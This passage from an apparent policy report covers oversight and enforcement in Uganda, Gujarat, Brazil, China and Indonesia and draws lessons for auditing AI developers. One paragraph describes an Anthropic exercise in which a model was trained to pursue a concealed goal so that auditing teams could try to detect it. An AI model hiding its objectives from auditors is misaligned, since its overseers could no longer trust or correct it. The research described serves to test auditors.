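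The councillors were badly placed to monitor officials. Most had not finished secondary school, while all the officials had university degrees, according to *a fear of oversight*, Nagawa's summary of the study. Of the officials Raffler's team interviewed, 22 percent wrongly said that councillors were not supposed to see basic documents such as account statements. Officials also administered the councillors' allowances. "The very person you are going to monitor controls your pocket," a former politician told Raffler, according to Raffler's interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

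Raffler randomly assigned 150 of the local governments to the programme and left 110 out. Councillors in the chosen places attended a one-day workshop on their rights and duties and on how to read a budget. They then received regular figures on how much money their area had been due and how much officials reported spending. The figures came as print-outs and through a free telephone hotline, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Budget Transparency and Political Oversight in Uganda*. In some places, the councillors' election rivals and local opinion leaders got the same training and information. Researchers surveyed the councillors after about eight months and again about a year later, when they also inspected 657 local projects.

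The effects depended on which party held the top posts. Raffler calls a local government aligned if the national ruling party held both its chair and the chair of the district above it. Of the 260 local governments, 178 were aligned. The estimates below come from the *Online Appendices for Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?* and are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A rise of 0.25 standard deviations would move a typical councillor ahead of about another tenth of the group.

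| Outcome | All local governments | Aligned | Non-aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight by councillors, overall | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Monitoring (asking for documents, visiting projects) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Access to documents | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Repercussions for contractors | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Users' satisfaction with projects | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.29 |
| Quality of projects on inspection | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.44 |

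In the aligned places, no change in oversight was clearly different from zero. In the other places, councillors asked for more documents and took more action against contractors who did poor work. Across the whole sample, the increase in monitoring came from requests for documents, while visits to projects hardly changed.

A councillor's own party mattered less than which party held the chairs. Opposition councillors did no more than before where the ruling party held both chairs. Elsewhere, ruling-party councillors improved by 0.21, and opposition and independent councillors by 0.34. Raffler told Picot that opposition members gain from exposing misuse of funds but need allies in leading posts to get anything changed. Ruling-party members depend on senior colleagues who may not welcome the exposure. When Raffler's team asked what would happen to a councillor who spoke up about misallocated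 funds, respondents in areas where the ruling party held both chairs thought the councillor somewhat more likely to face obstacles in the next campaign or lose programmes for the parish. The differences were small, so fear is probably only part of the explanation.

Raffler's account of the results changed over time. The working paper, *Eyes On, Hands Off* (2016), reported more oversight only in areas with some party competition. The published article emphasizes whether local leaders belong to the dominant party, and adds that politicians under its control fear uncovering mismanagement. The difference matters to a funder because, if competition drove the results, training councillors' rivals should have helped, but it had no additional effect (−0.01). The average winning margin was 54 percentage points, and 38 percent of councillors had run unopposed, so a rival with budget information posed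 little threat. Competition can still matter. EGAP's *Strengthening Local Political Accountability Through Information in Uganda* reports that in another Ugandan experiment, early publicity about politicians' performance motivated them only where they faced at least some pressure from a rival party.

The evidence that services improved is much weaker than the evidence on oversight. In non-aligned areas, the estimated gain in project quality was 0.44 with Raffler's standard statistical controls, 0.21 with a different set and −0.18 with none, and only the first was statistically distinguishable from zero. When Raffler corrects for the number of main outcomes tested, in the appendices, only the increase in oversight passes the usual 5 percent threshold. That increase is also about 0.2 without controls, which makes it fairly believable.

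Alignment was not randomly assigned, however. Non-aligned areas had more candidates per seat and somewhat better-educated residents, and either might make councillors more active. Raffler also chose the comparison by alignment only after the eight-month survey, which supplied most of the oversight measure. Raffler did specify the comparison in advance for the later data on services, but those results are fragile.

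There was no sign that councillors used the information to enrich themselves, as some Indonesian members had used their committees. Their allowances and household wealth did not rise. When councillors were asked for the most important thing they had learned, 59 percent of those who answered named something about their rights and responsibilities, and only 11 percent named budget information. The programme may have worked largely by telling councillors what they were allowed to do, which is cheap. But even that changed little where their leaders preferred not to know.

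### Start with an issue or with the institution

Donors who accept that incentives matter still have to decide what kind of programme to offer. An institutional programme teaches general parliamentary skills, such as running a committee or keeping records. An issue-based programme helps members with a particular problem, such as violence against women, and donors hope that members will develop better habits in the process. Earlier reviews favoured issue-based programmes because they give members something they want, while institutional reforms often failed when people who preferred the existing arrangements resisted them.

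In a paper for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments and parties abroad, Susan Dodsworth and Nic Cheeseman think the choice depends on the parliament. They draw mainly on 11 of the foundation's programmes from 2012 to 2015. In a new provincial assembly in the Democratic Republic of Congo that other donors had largely ignored, members welcomed almost any help, including lessons in procedure. In Kyrgyzstan, where donors already ran several large programmes, some participants found procedure boring. The foundation shifted its attention to regional committee hearings, where residents could raise problems such as a poor water supply. This gave members a better reason to take part.

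Issue-based programmes can also succeed on the issue without changing the parliament much. With the foundation's help, women legislators and campaigners from 11 countries in the Middle East and North Africa drafted a model law on violence against women, but they struggled to turn it into national legislation. Dodsworth and Cheeseman therefore suggest mixing the approaches over the life of a parliament. Their evidence comes largely from the foundation's own staff and reports, so it is more useful for choosing between designs than for showing that any of them works.

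Both kinds of programme need the consent of whoever runs the parliament. In Armenia, parliament's chief of staff ended USAID's help ahead of schedule, although the project had given the administration new capabilities. Biddle also notes that parliaments set up working budget analysis units only when their key figures are committed to them. The guide reproduces Power's principles for political programmes but advises staff to present their approach as technical. The two can be compatible, because a donor can study the politics closely and still describe the project in a way that alarms nobody.

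### Countries with strong legislatures

Aid has a poor record of strengthening legislatures, but countries with stronger legislatures tend to be better governed. *Bringing the Legislature Back In* (Tusalem 2021) compared 150 countries from 1996 to 2016. Countries whose legislatures had more influence over the executive, more autonomy, more formal powers and more institutional capacity tended to have more effective government, less corruption and a stronger rule of law. The pattern also held among developing countries alone.

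Good government may produce strong legislatures as well as result from them, so strengthening legislatures elsewhere might not improve government. Tusalem acknowledges this but replies that legislatures usually come first and gain their power gradually. That reply helps only a little, because the effects of a legislature's gradual gain in power are hard to separate from those of other slow changes, such as in a country's wealth or party system. Political will could also cause both strong legislatures and good government, since leaders who accept limits on their power are likely to tolerate a strong legislature and to govern better in other ways.

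Even if strong legislatures do cause better government, donors may have been funding the wrong things. Websites and workshops add little to much of what Tusalem counts as strength, such as autonomy and power over the executive, because leaders grant it or members win it from them, as members did in Kenya.

### After USAID

In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than four fifths of USAID's programmes, and on July 1 it closed the agency and moved the remaining work to the State Department. Parliaments in poorer countries lost one of their most active foreign supporters. The European Commission, UNDP and the Westminster Foundation have continued to work with parliaments, but Britain, which funds the foundation, has also been cutting its aid budget.

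It is too early to say how much of USAID's work will last. Biddle expected parliaments that control their own staffing and pay to be more likely to build lasting expertise, so a budget office on parliament's payroll should be more likely to last than one that depended on project money. USAID's closure also shows that a body that depends on one foreign government can lose its funding if an election there removes the political will to support it.

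### What carries over to AI

The Ugandan results suggest that a funder who wants a legislature to oversee AI should first ask whom a finding would embarrass. New analysts are more likely to help a committee whose chair would gain from exposing a failure than one whose chair owes the post to the minister responsible. Weak incentives to expose the government are a particular problem in parliamentary systems, where the majority keeps it in office. Funding researchers only for opposition members may also achieve little if those members cannot call a witness without the majority's agreement. An election, such as the American midterms of November 2026, can change who chairs a committee, so a funder should reassess the chair's incentives after each one.

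Party membership may be a poorer guide to legislators' alignment on AI than it was in Uganda. The Illinois audit bill passed almost unanimously, so support for AI oversight can cross party lines. Opposition can too, since a member with a new data centre in the district may be reluctant to criticise its owner whichever party is in power. An assessor would need to look at local investment and campaign money as well as party membership.

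Legislators overseeing AI will probably find it harder to get information than councillors in Uganda did. The Ugandan finance ministry already had the spending figures and was willing to share them. AI companies hold most of the important information, and a safety institute may hold the rest in confidence. Members of the US Congress who ask about CAISI, for example, depend on what the executive chooses to tell them unless they can compel an answer. Giving legislators a right to see test results, in private if necessary, should therefore come before hiring a large research staff.

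The training transfers badly to AI oversight. A councillor can learn in a day how to check whether a contractor has built a latrine properly, but no workshop will enable a legislator to judge whether a model is safe. Legislatures in rich countries already have the libraries, offices and websites that donors bought elsewhere. They are more likely to need a few permanent specialists, paid well enough to stay. An issue-based approach probably suits these older institutions. An inquiry into the break-ins of July 2026, for instance, would give members a reason to learn the subject, and they could use it to require companies to report regularly.

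National legislators also have different ways of punishing poor work. Ugandan councillors could press officials to withhold a contractor's payment, which would affect an AI company only where the government is a large customer. A national legislature can change the law by raising a low cap on fines, setting a deadline for a regulator's decisions, or letting citizens sue when the attorney general will not. If a handful of analysts helped a willing committee win even one of these changes, they could do more for enforcement than many more inspectors working under the old rules.

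## Paying for more inspectors and auditors

A funder who cannot change what ministers or legislators want can still pay for more people to check on companies. Economists can test this spending well because a regulator often supervises hundreds of factories or towns, and researchers can randomly choose which ones get extra scrutiny. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran two experiments at the same time with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Doubling inspections barely reduced pollution, but changing who chose and paid private auditors reduced it noticeably.

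### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants and has too few staff to visit them as often as the rules require. Most plants have installed the pollution control equipment that the law demands, and it works well when they use it. An inspector's main task is therefore to make sure that owners run it.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report what happened when the board roughly doubled inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. The board normally chooses which plants to visit, but it had to assign these extra visits at random. The other plants carried on as before and served as the comparison.

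With the extra visits, inspectors found many more plants above the legal limit, but no additional plants at five or ten times the limit. The board issued more citations. Pollution fell only slightly, mainly because some plants that would have been just over the limit moved to just under it.

The economists blame poor targeting. The board already had a rough idea of who the worst polluters were. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ten times. The experiment's random visits mostly went to ordinary plants. They doubled these plants' chance of inspection, but the chance of punishment was close to zero because the board punishes only extreme violations. According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary of the study, an average plant would escape a penalty even if inspectors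 came every day.

Duflo and colleagues then used the results to model how the board chooses its visits. They estimate that inspections the board directs itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure comes from a simulation in which they assume that the board chooses visits to reduce pollution as much as possible. That seems fair for Gujarat, where the board did concentrate on the dirtiest plants. But a regulator under the influence of industry could use the same freedom to avoid inspecting the firms it favors. A sensible compromise might be to let inspectors choose most of their visits and assign a small share at random, which would show whether they were overlooking any polluters.

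Even the board's own choices were based on poor information. An inspector typically measured a plant's emissions for about half an hour, a couple of times a year, and couldn't tell what it emitted the rest of the time.

### Was the board unwilling to punish?

The board was willing to punish plants, so a lack of will does not explain why it had more violations on file but behaviour changed little. During the previous year, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the audit experiment. According to its files, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases above ten times the limit.

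A regulator whose leaders wanted to shield industry would be unlikely to shut down the worst offenders. The board's penalties may instead have been too blunt for smaller violations. Closing a factory for slightly exceeding a limit would be disproportionate, so the board mostly sent moderate polluters letters and citations. Microeconomic Insights suggests that penalties may be rare because they are so harsh, and recommends milder, more certain ones, such as a tax on emissions. Hiring more inspectors could not create such a penalty, and introducing one may well require legislators to act, so political will would still matter, though in the legislature rather than at the regulator.

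The experiment does not rule out unwillingness either, because the researchers randomized inspections and not officials' attitudes. If the board could have punished moderate polluters but chose not to, that was forbearance. A better test would be to let the board impose modest fines quickly and see whether it did. The same test would be useful in AI, where a regulator that can only send letters or ban a model will probably rely on letters, regardless of how strict its leaders want to be.

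### Changing who pays the auditor

Gujarat also had private auditors. In 1996 the state's High Court, responding to the perceived failure of inspections, ordered plants with high pollution potential to commission an environmental audit every year. Auditors visited three times a year, took readings and sent a report to the plant and the board. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and a fresh certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the board disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors.

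The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, on the grounds that the regulator never followed them up, and lost. The regulator's inaction was at least partly a reasonable response to bad information, though an outsider might have blamed it on a lack of will.

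*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different auditing system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new rules.

| | Usual system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
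| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20 percent without warning |

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the usual system to see how inaccurate the auditors' readings were. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were above the limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention.

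Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, but they were still not completely honest. For the same particles, 39 percent of their readings were in the convenient band, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the comparison plants. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the board. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increase it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings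 are genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

The auditors' skills had not changed. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard under the new rules. Training would not have helped these firms, because they already knew how to measure pollution and gained more by not doing it.

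Money did matter, since an honest audit costs more than a made-up one and the new fee was almost twice the old average. But Duflo and colleagues argue that without checks, auditors would have pocketed a higher fee or passed some of it back to the plant. The parts of the reform probably depended on each other. Re-checks would be less effective if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and so would random assignment if the fee did not cover laboratory costs.

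The researchers introduced most of these changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that auditors became more candid. This evidence is weaker than the rest because every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time.

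The new system also did nothing about plants that avoided audits. Each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group submitted no report. Some had closed or disputed that the rules covered them, and others risked a penalty.

Both experiments gave the same regulator more information, but only the audits did much good, probably because the extra inspections were mostly brief visits to plants the board would not have punished anyway. The audits produced three sets of readings a year at each participating plant, including the very dirty ones, which the board was already willing to act against. If the board had never closed a factory, owners would have had much less reason to care whether the auditor told the truth.

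The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300, though they stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions. *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, a project page from the economic growth research centre IGC, reports that the board later issued new guidelines based on the findings. But the trial lasted only two years, and the colleges that repeat the readings could eventually collude with the auditors.

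### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's experience is more encouraging for funders of audits. The federal government sends the country's mayors large sums for schools, health care and sanitation, and some of them steal part of it. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office (CGU) began choosing municipalities to audit by public lottery. It sends 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two to go through the accounts, inspect building sites and check that services exist. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

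The lottery chose some municipalities more than once, so researchers could compare places that had been audited before with places facing their first audit. Only chance determined which group a place was in. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made subsequent legal action 20 percent more likely.

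An 8 percent reduction is modest, but the audits also affected places that the auditors never visited. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by about 7.5 percent in municipalities with local media. Local radio stations reported the results, and mayors paid attention. According to one activist's blog, when the radio announced a mayor's arrest in 2010, the mayor of a neighbouring town left in a small aeroplane. Including these effects, Avis and colleagues estimate that the audits prevented about 567,000 reais of corruption per municipality per year. The average municipality received 15 million reais in federal transfers.

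Mayors seem to have feared prosecution more than losing votes. Avis and colleagues used a model to separate the possible reasons for the decline and attribute 72 percent of it to the legal consequences of being caught. The exact share depends on the model, but Brazil's records also support this explanation. The CGU sends its reports to federal prosecutors, the police and the courts, and publishes them online. Courts convicted fewer than 50 mayors of misconduct in 2004 and more than 400 in 2009, and a conviction bars a mayor from office for at least five years. Police and prosecutors used the audits to choose targets and build cases, though the audits were only one cause of the increase in convictions.

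Where punishment was less likely, the audits achieved less. Avis and colleagues found no reduction in mismanagement, such as incomplete paperwork or badly stored food, for which a mayor presumably risks little. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied how the same audits affected appointed officials. The only short-run improvement they found was in management practices, which lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities. They call this surprising because Brazilian law allows severe punishment of corrupt officials. The two studies' findings on management differ somewhat, perhaps because the researchers measured it differently, but neither suggests that an audit reforms a whole administration.

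The audits also avoided much of the problem of political will, because mayors controlled neither the auditors nor the federal police. The auditors were well paid, won their posts in competitive examinations and could not choose which projects to examine. A national government loses little by exposing a small-town mayor, and it might have been much less willing to support a lottery that picked its own ministries. The national government also kept control of the programme's budget, and the number of lotteries varied, with seven in one year and one in another.

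This unpredictability may have made the audits more effective, since mayors had to guess how likely another one was. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could predict audits, reports published just before an election reduced corruption at first, but Avis and colleagues note that the effect later disappeared.

### China's central inspections

In China, the national leadership changed environmental enforcement by putting pressure on local officials. Local environmental bureaus had long depended on local governments for their budgets and senior appointments, and those governments wanted economic growth. In early 2016 the leadership began sending inspection teams to the provinces, first as a trial in Hebei, the steelmaking province that surrounds Beijing. By the end of 2017 the teams had visited all 31 mainland provinces.

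Officials of ministerial rank led the teams. Each team stayed for about a month, interviewed provincial leaders, took complaints from the public, and passed cases to local authorities with instructions to report back. The inspectors examined how local leaders had handled pollution as well as what factories had emitted, so an official who had protected a polluter could now lose their career for it.

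According to the environment ministry, the first round led to penalties for about 29,000 companies and disciplinary action against about 18,000 officials. Fines came to roughly 1.4 billion yuan, or less than 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) per company. Fines that small would not deter a steelworks, so the threat to officials' careers probably had more effect. The local bureaus could not have hired and trained many new inspectors in the weeks before a team arrived, which suggests they could have enforced the rules all along.

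These totals measure enforcement activity rather than its effect on pollution. Studies have generally found that air quality improved while the inspectors were in a province, but several found that much of the gain faded after they left. When teams returned to many provinces in 2018, they found places where local governments had only pretended to fix the problems. The evidence is weaker than in Brazil or Gujarat because the order of the visits was not random and China was running other anti-pollution campaigns at the same time.

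Sudden political will also led to some clumsy enforcement. To protect themselves, some local governments closed whole groups of factories, including ones that met the standards, until the ministry told them to stop. A local government that knew which factories were breaking the rules could have spared the others, so good monitoring helps even a very determined leader. A foreign donor or a foundation could pay for that monitoring, but its money could not have brought about the decision to send the teams.

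### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

Outside checks on AI companies look a lot like Gujarat's old audit system. When the Illinois audits begin, each auditor will know that the company it is checking decides whether to rehire it the following year. There are also very few developers to work for, so losing one client could cost an audit firm much of its business.

Existing voluntary testing has similar problems. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it offers to pay all of its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. It also reviews what they want to publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The payment rule prevents OpenAI from directly buying a favourable finding, but a tester may still worry about losing the next contract if its report is harsh.

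A tester that refuses payment from a company is more independent of it but still needs its cooperation. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication because METR had seen sensitive information. METR said its other published reports had not required such approval. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed METR's conclusions, but a company that can withhold both access and permission to publish has considerable influence over a tester even without paying it.

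New York City has required audits of some AI systems since 2023. Employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary. The employer or its supplier pays, and the employer judges whether its tool falls under the law. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked at 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders cannot easily tell which.

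In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the New York City department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department may have lacked expertise or interest, but these numbers are not enough to tell which.

Some American proposals would have public bodies license AI auditors. That should keep out incompetent firms, but Gujarat's auditors were officially certified and still filed false reports. Licensing would help more if the licensing body also chose each company's auditor, or at least stopped companies from dismissing auditors they disliked.

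Assigning auditors at random each year would be awkward in AI. Few organisations can audit a leading developer, some will have worked for its rivals, and a new auditor may need months to understand the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for industries like this, such as financial auditing. A public body could appoint an auditor for, say, three years and pay it from a levy on developers. Illinois already charges developers fees, so a levy for auditors would not be a big departure there, though it would probably require changing the law.

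Re-checks are harder to apply to AI audits, which often end in a judgement instead of a measurement. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a company has "substantially complied" with its safety rules. A second team can still repeat the technical tests, as long as the developer keeps the same version of the model available. A bonus for accuracy would make sense only for results that another team can reproduce.

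A regulator could also test auditors by asking them to examine a model with a known fault. In a similar exercise at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams of the company's own researchers to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. This was one small exercise, but it suggests that AI auditors, unlike those in Gujarat, may lack the tools and access to find the truth, a problem that changing who pays them would not fix.

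An honest report also has to reach someone who can act on it. The CGU's reports went to police, prosecutors, courts and the public at the same time, so no single official could suppress them. In Illinois, the public will see only the company's redacted copy. Some redactions are necessary, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But the auditor could send the complete report straight to the regulator and say publicly whether the company redacted any serious finding.

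A funder could pay for some of this without a new law. It could fund a second team to repeat tests that developers have already commissioned, if the developers agree to give the team access. The Gujarat researchers re-checked one reading in five because they had hundreds of plants to cover. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a funder could afford to have the most important tests repeated for each.

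## Creating an independent agency

Brazil's auditors could expose corrupt mayors partly because the mayors had no control over them. Reformers have tried to give overseers similar protection from ministers by creating independent agencies, which can make decisions without a minister's approval. Since the 1990s many governments have set them up, often with donors' money and advice, to fight corruption, supervise banks, or regulate electricity and telephone companies. The results have mostly been disappointing, but a few agencies have done far more than politicians wanted.

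### Why reformers want distance from ministers

Governments created independent regulators partly to make their promises to investors more believable. Once a company has built a power station, ministers can win votes by holding down the price of electricity, so companies that expect this do not build. Estache and Wren-Lewis (2012), in *Supranational Infrastructure Regulation*, give two reasons why an independent regulator helps. The regulator may have different priorities from the government, much as an independent central banker may care more about inflation than ministers do. Ministers who want to break the promise also need the regulator's consent. Both reasons apply equally to a promise to fine companies that break the rules.

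Reformers also create new agencies when they distrust the old ones. After 32 years of authoritarian rule under Suharto, Indonesians saw most law enforcement institutions as corrupt, according to Verfassungsblog's *Reinstating Corruption*. Few expected the police to investigate themselves, so Indonesia founded a separate anti-corruption commission.

Countries also created independent regulators partly because they were fashionable. Estache (2016), in *Institutions for Infrastructure in Developing Countries*, describes a standard package of deregulation, privatisation and independent regulators that reformers applied to countries as different as Mexico and Mali. By 2004, two thirds of developing countries had some form of independent regulator for telecoms, 54 percent for electricity and 23 percent for water.

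### Independence in law and in practice

An agency's legal independence depends mainly on who appoints its head, who can dismiss them, and who controls its budget. A determined government can get around legal protections in any of these areas.

| | Typical protection in law | How a government can get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | Parliament or an outside panel shares the choice, and the term outlasts an election | Choose someone loyal, or leave the post empty |
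| Dismissal | Only for serious misconduct, with a right of appeal | Abolish the post, or rewrite the agency's law |
| Budget | Fees from the industry, or funding fixed for several years | Delay the money, cap salaries, or change the fees |

Many agencies lack even the legal protections. Estache and Wren-Lewis cite a 2002 survey of utility regulators in which two thirds needed government approval for their budgets and a third had to pay salaries set by the government.

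Actual independence is harder to observe, because it matters only when an agency wants to do something that the government dislikes. If the agency goes ahead and its director, budget and powers survive, it is probably independent. Staff expertise helps, since a minister will find it harder to overrule a regulator that understands the industry much better than the ministry does. Regulators that leave technical work to consultants lose some of this advantage, according to research that Estache and Wren-Lewis review. Funding permanent specialists may therefore make a regulator a little more independent as well as more capable.

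The best-known AI oversight bodies have little legal independence from political leaders. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, AISI belongs to a British ministry, and CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce.

### Isomorphic mimicry

Some agencies have a model law, a new building and trained staff, but do very little. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) argue in *Looking Like a State* that this kind of isomorphic mimicry, or copying of outward form, lets an organisation keep its support while hiding that it does not work. They took the idea from sociologists who study why organisations come to resemble each other.

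In one of their examples, a foreign assistance mission spent millions of dollars on a modern courthouse and jail in the Solomon Islands after violent unrest in the early 2000s. Officials used the courthouse only twice in its first year, while magistrates rarely visited and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) explains how funders can unintentionally encourage this. An organisation can win money and staff by getting results, or by resembling organisations that get results elsewhere. Donors have to justify their spending fairly quickly, often before corruption has had time to fall, so they reward governments for passing new laws. Governments are happy to pass them because a law that nobody applies does their allies no harm. In Liberia and Afghanistan, rules requiring competitive bidding for public contracts helped bring in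 loans and debt relief whether or not officials followed the rules.

The agency's own people then adapt, even if everyone involved is sincere. Its head learns that keeping to the agreed plan brings in more money and is less risky than trying something new. Junior staff follow procedures because nobody measures anything else. Since a country has only one anti-corruption agency or banking supervisor, no rival can show that it is doing badly. If the agency's failure becomes obvious, more training seems a sensible remedy, because the staff nearly always lack some skill.

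A funder can look for mimicry by comparing an agency's rules with its practice. Mozambique's system for managing public money scored higher than nearly every other African country's on a scale donors had designed. But it averaged a B on indicators of new laws and procedures, and a C on indicators of what officials did with them. Officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

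Funders can also encourage mimicry by defining the problem as the lack of an AI regulator, because founding one then counts as a solution even if companies keep releasing models with known dangerous faults. If funders instead define the problem as the release of such models, a new regulator counts as progress only once fewer companies release them.

It also helps to check whether an agency reports anything beyond its budget, training courses and equipment. In 1996 researchers found that 48 percent of teachers were absent from rural schools in the Indian states they surveyed. In 2001 India began a national programme that paid for more teachers, training and better buildings, and enrolment rose. When the researchers returned in 2008, the preliminary figure for absence was again 48 percent. Spending and enrolment figures alone would have made the programme look like a success.

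The most convincing sign that an enforcement agency works is probably a case against someone the government needs. Workshops are weaker evidence because an agency can hold them for years without annoying anybody, which is impossible when it prosecutes a minister.

A new agency needs rules and an office before it can oversee anyone, so it is normal for it to exist for a year or two without doing any oversight. As with political will, a funder should agree in advance on which signs to look for, and the most useful one here is a date for the agency's first real cases.

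### Anti-corruption agencies

Anti-corruption agencies are a hard test of independence because they may have to investigate the people who control their budgets. U4's *Mapping evidence gaps in anti-corruption* (2012) reviewed research on many kinds of reform and found few studies that credibly measured effects. It reported "fair evidence" that these agencies had generally been ineffective. The World Bank's later *Anticorruption agencies* observed that they were still struggling to show a clear and significant impact almost two decades after the UN Convention against Corruption.

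Lack of political will is a common explanation for ineffective anti-corruption agencies. Open Society Foundations' *Effectiveness of Anti-Corruption Agencies in West Africa* (2016), which covers six countries, reports that it usually takes the form of governments interfering in the agencies' work, underfunding them, or letting them prosecute selectively. The usual targets of these prosecutions are political rivals and members of previous governments. A long list of prosecutions can therefore mislead, because a busy agency may still be doing what the president wants. An assessor needs to know who the defendants are as well as how many there are.

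Corruption is also hard to measure because people hide it, and it rises or falls for many reasons unrelated to the agency. Transparency International's *The relationship between anti-corruption agencies, robust enforcement and economic development* notes that researchers have struggled since at least 2002 to trace changes in corruption to an agency's work. Some agencies may have done more good than studies have shown.

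### Indonesia's KPK

Indonesia's anti-corruption commission, the KPK, is the strongest counterexample to the view that such agencies are useless. A 2002 law made it independent and let it investigate, prosecute and tap telephones. Between 2003 and 2009 it reportedly brought more than 40 prosecutions against governors, ministers, judges, members of parliament and other senior officials, and won all of them. According to a former KPK chairman's figures, cited by the law firm Reed Smith (2020), the commission opened 498 investigations, began 433 prosecutions and named 608 suspects from 2015 to 2019. Those it successfully prosecuted included Setya Novanto, a former chairman of Golkar, one of the country's largest parties.

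The KPK, Indonesia's anti-corruption agency, may have achieved its perfect early conviction record by taking only cases it expected to win, and convictions alone do not prove that corruption fell. But it prosecuted the leader of a major party, which an agency that existed only for show would not have done.

The KPK's success made it enemies in parliament, which tried to reduce its powers as early as 2011, according to RSIS (2019), a research institute in Singapore. These attempts failed for years, which the legal scholar Simon Butt, in *Indonesian Anticorruption Institutions at Risk, Part 2*, credits mainly to the commission's strong leadership and public support. Crowds demonstrated in its defence, so politicians who attacked it risked angering voters.

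In September 2019 parliament finally changed the law, taking just 12 days. The new law moved the KPK into the executive branch, made its staff state employees, and created a five-member supervisory board chosen by the president. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that investigators would need the board's permission for raids, wiretaps and confiscations. A serving police general became the commission's new chairman. East Asia Forum's *The weakening of Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission* (2020) argues that President Joko Widodo agreed to the changes because he was indebted to the party bosses who had backed his re-election that year.

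The Jakarta Post's *Desacralizing anticorruption agency does not defang KPK* (2019) sets out supporters' case that the change gave the KPK a normal legal status. Their concern about wiretaps was reasonable, since an agency that approves its own surveillance could easily abuse it. But a court could have approved the wiretaps instead, without giving the president's appointees a say in investigations of the president's allies.

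Transparency International's Indonesian branch assessed the commission (KPK) in 2023 and rated five of nine indicators of its independence as poor, according to Indoleft's *KPK's independence, integrity and performance plummet after 2019 KPK Law revisions* (2023). The public had come to doubt the KPK's independence, particularly in cases involving politicians. The branch campaigns against corruption and is hardly neutral, but its judgement is consistent with the likely effects of the 2019 revisions.

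For about 16 years, independence made up for much of the missing political will. It rested on a law that reformers had passed soon after Suharto fell, and the public made interference politically risky. Independence can preserve political will from an earlier period, but it is unlikely to work where there never was any. It is also fragile if it depends on an ordinary law, because the politicians the agency investigates can vote to change it.

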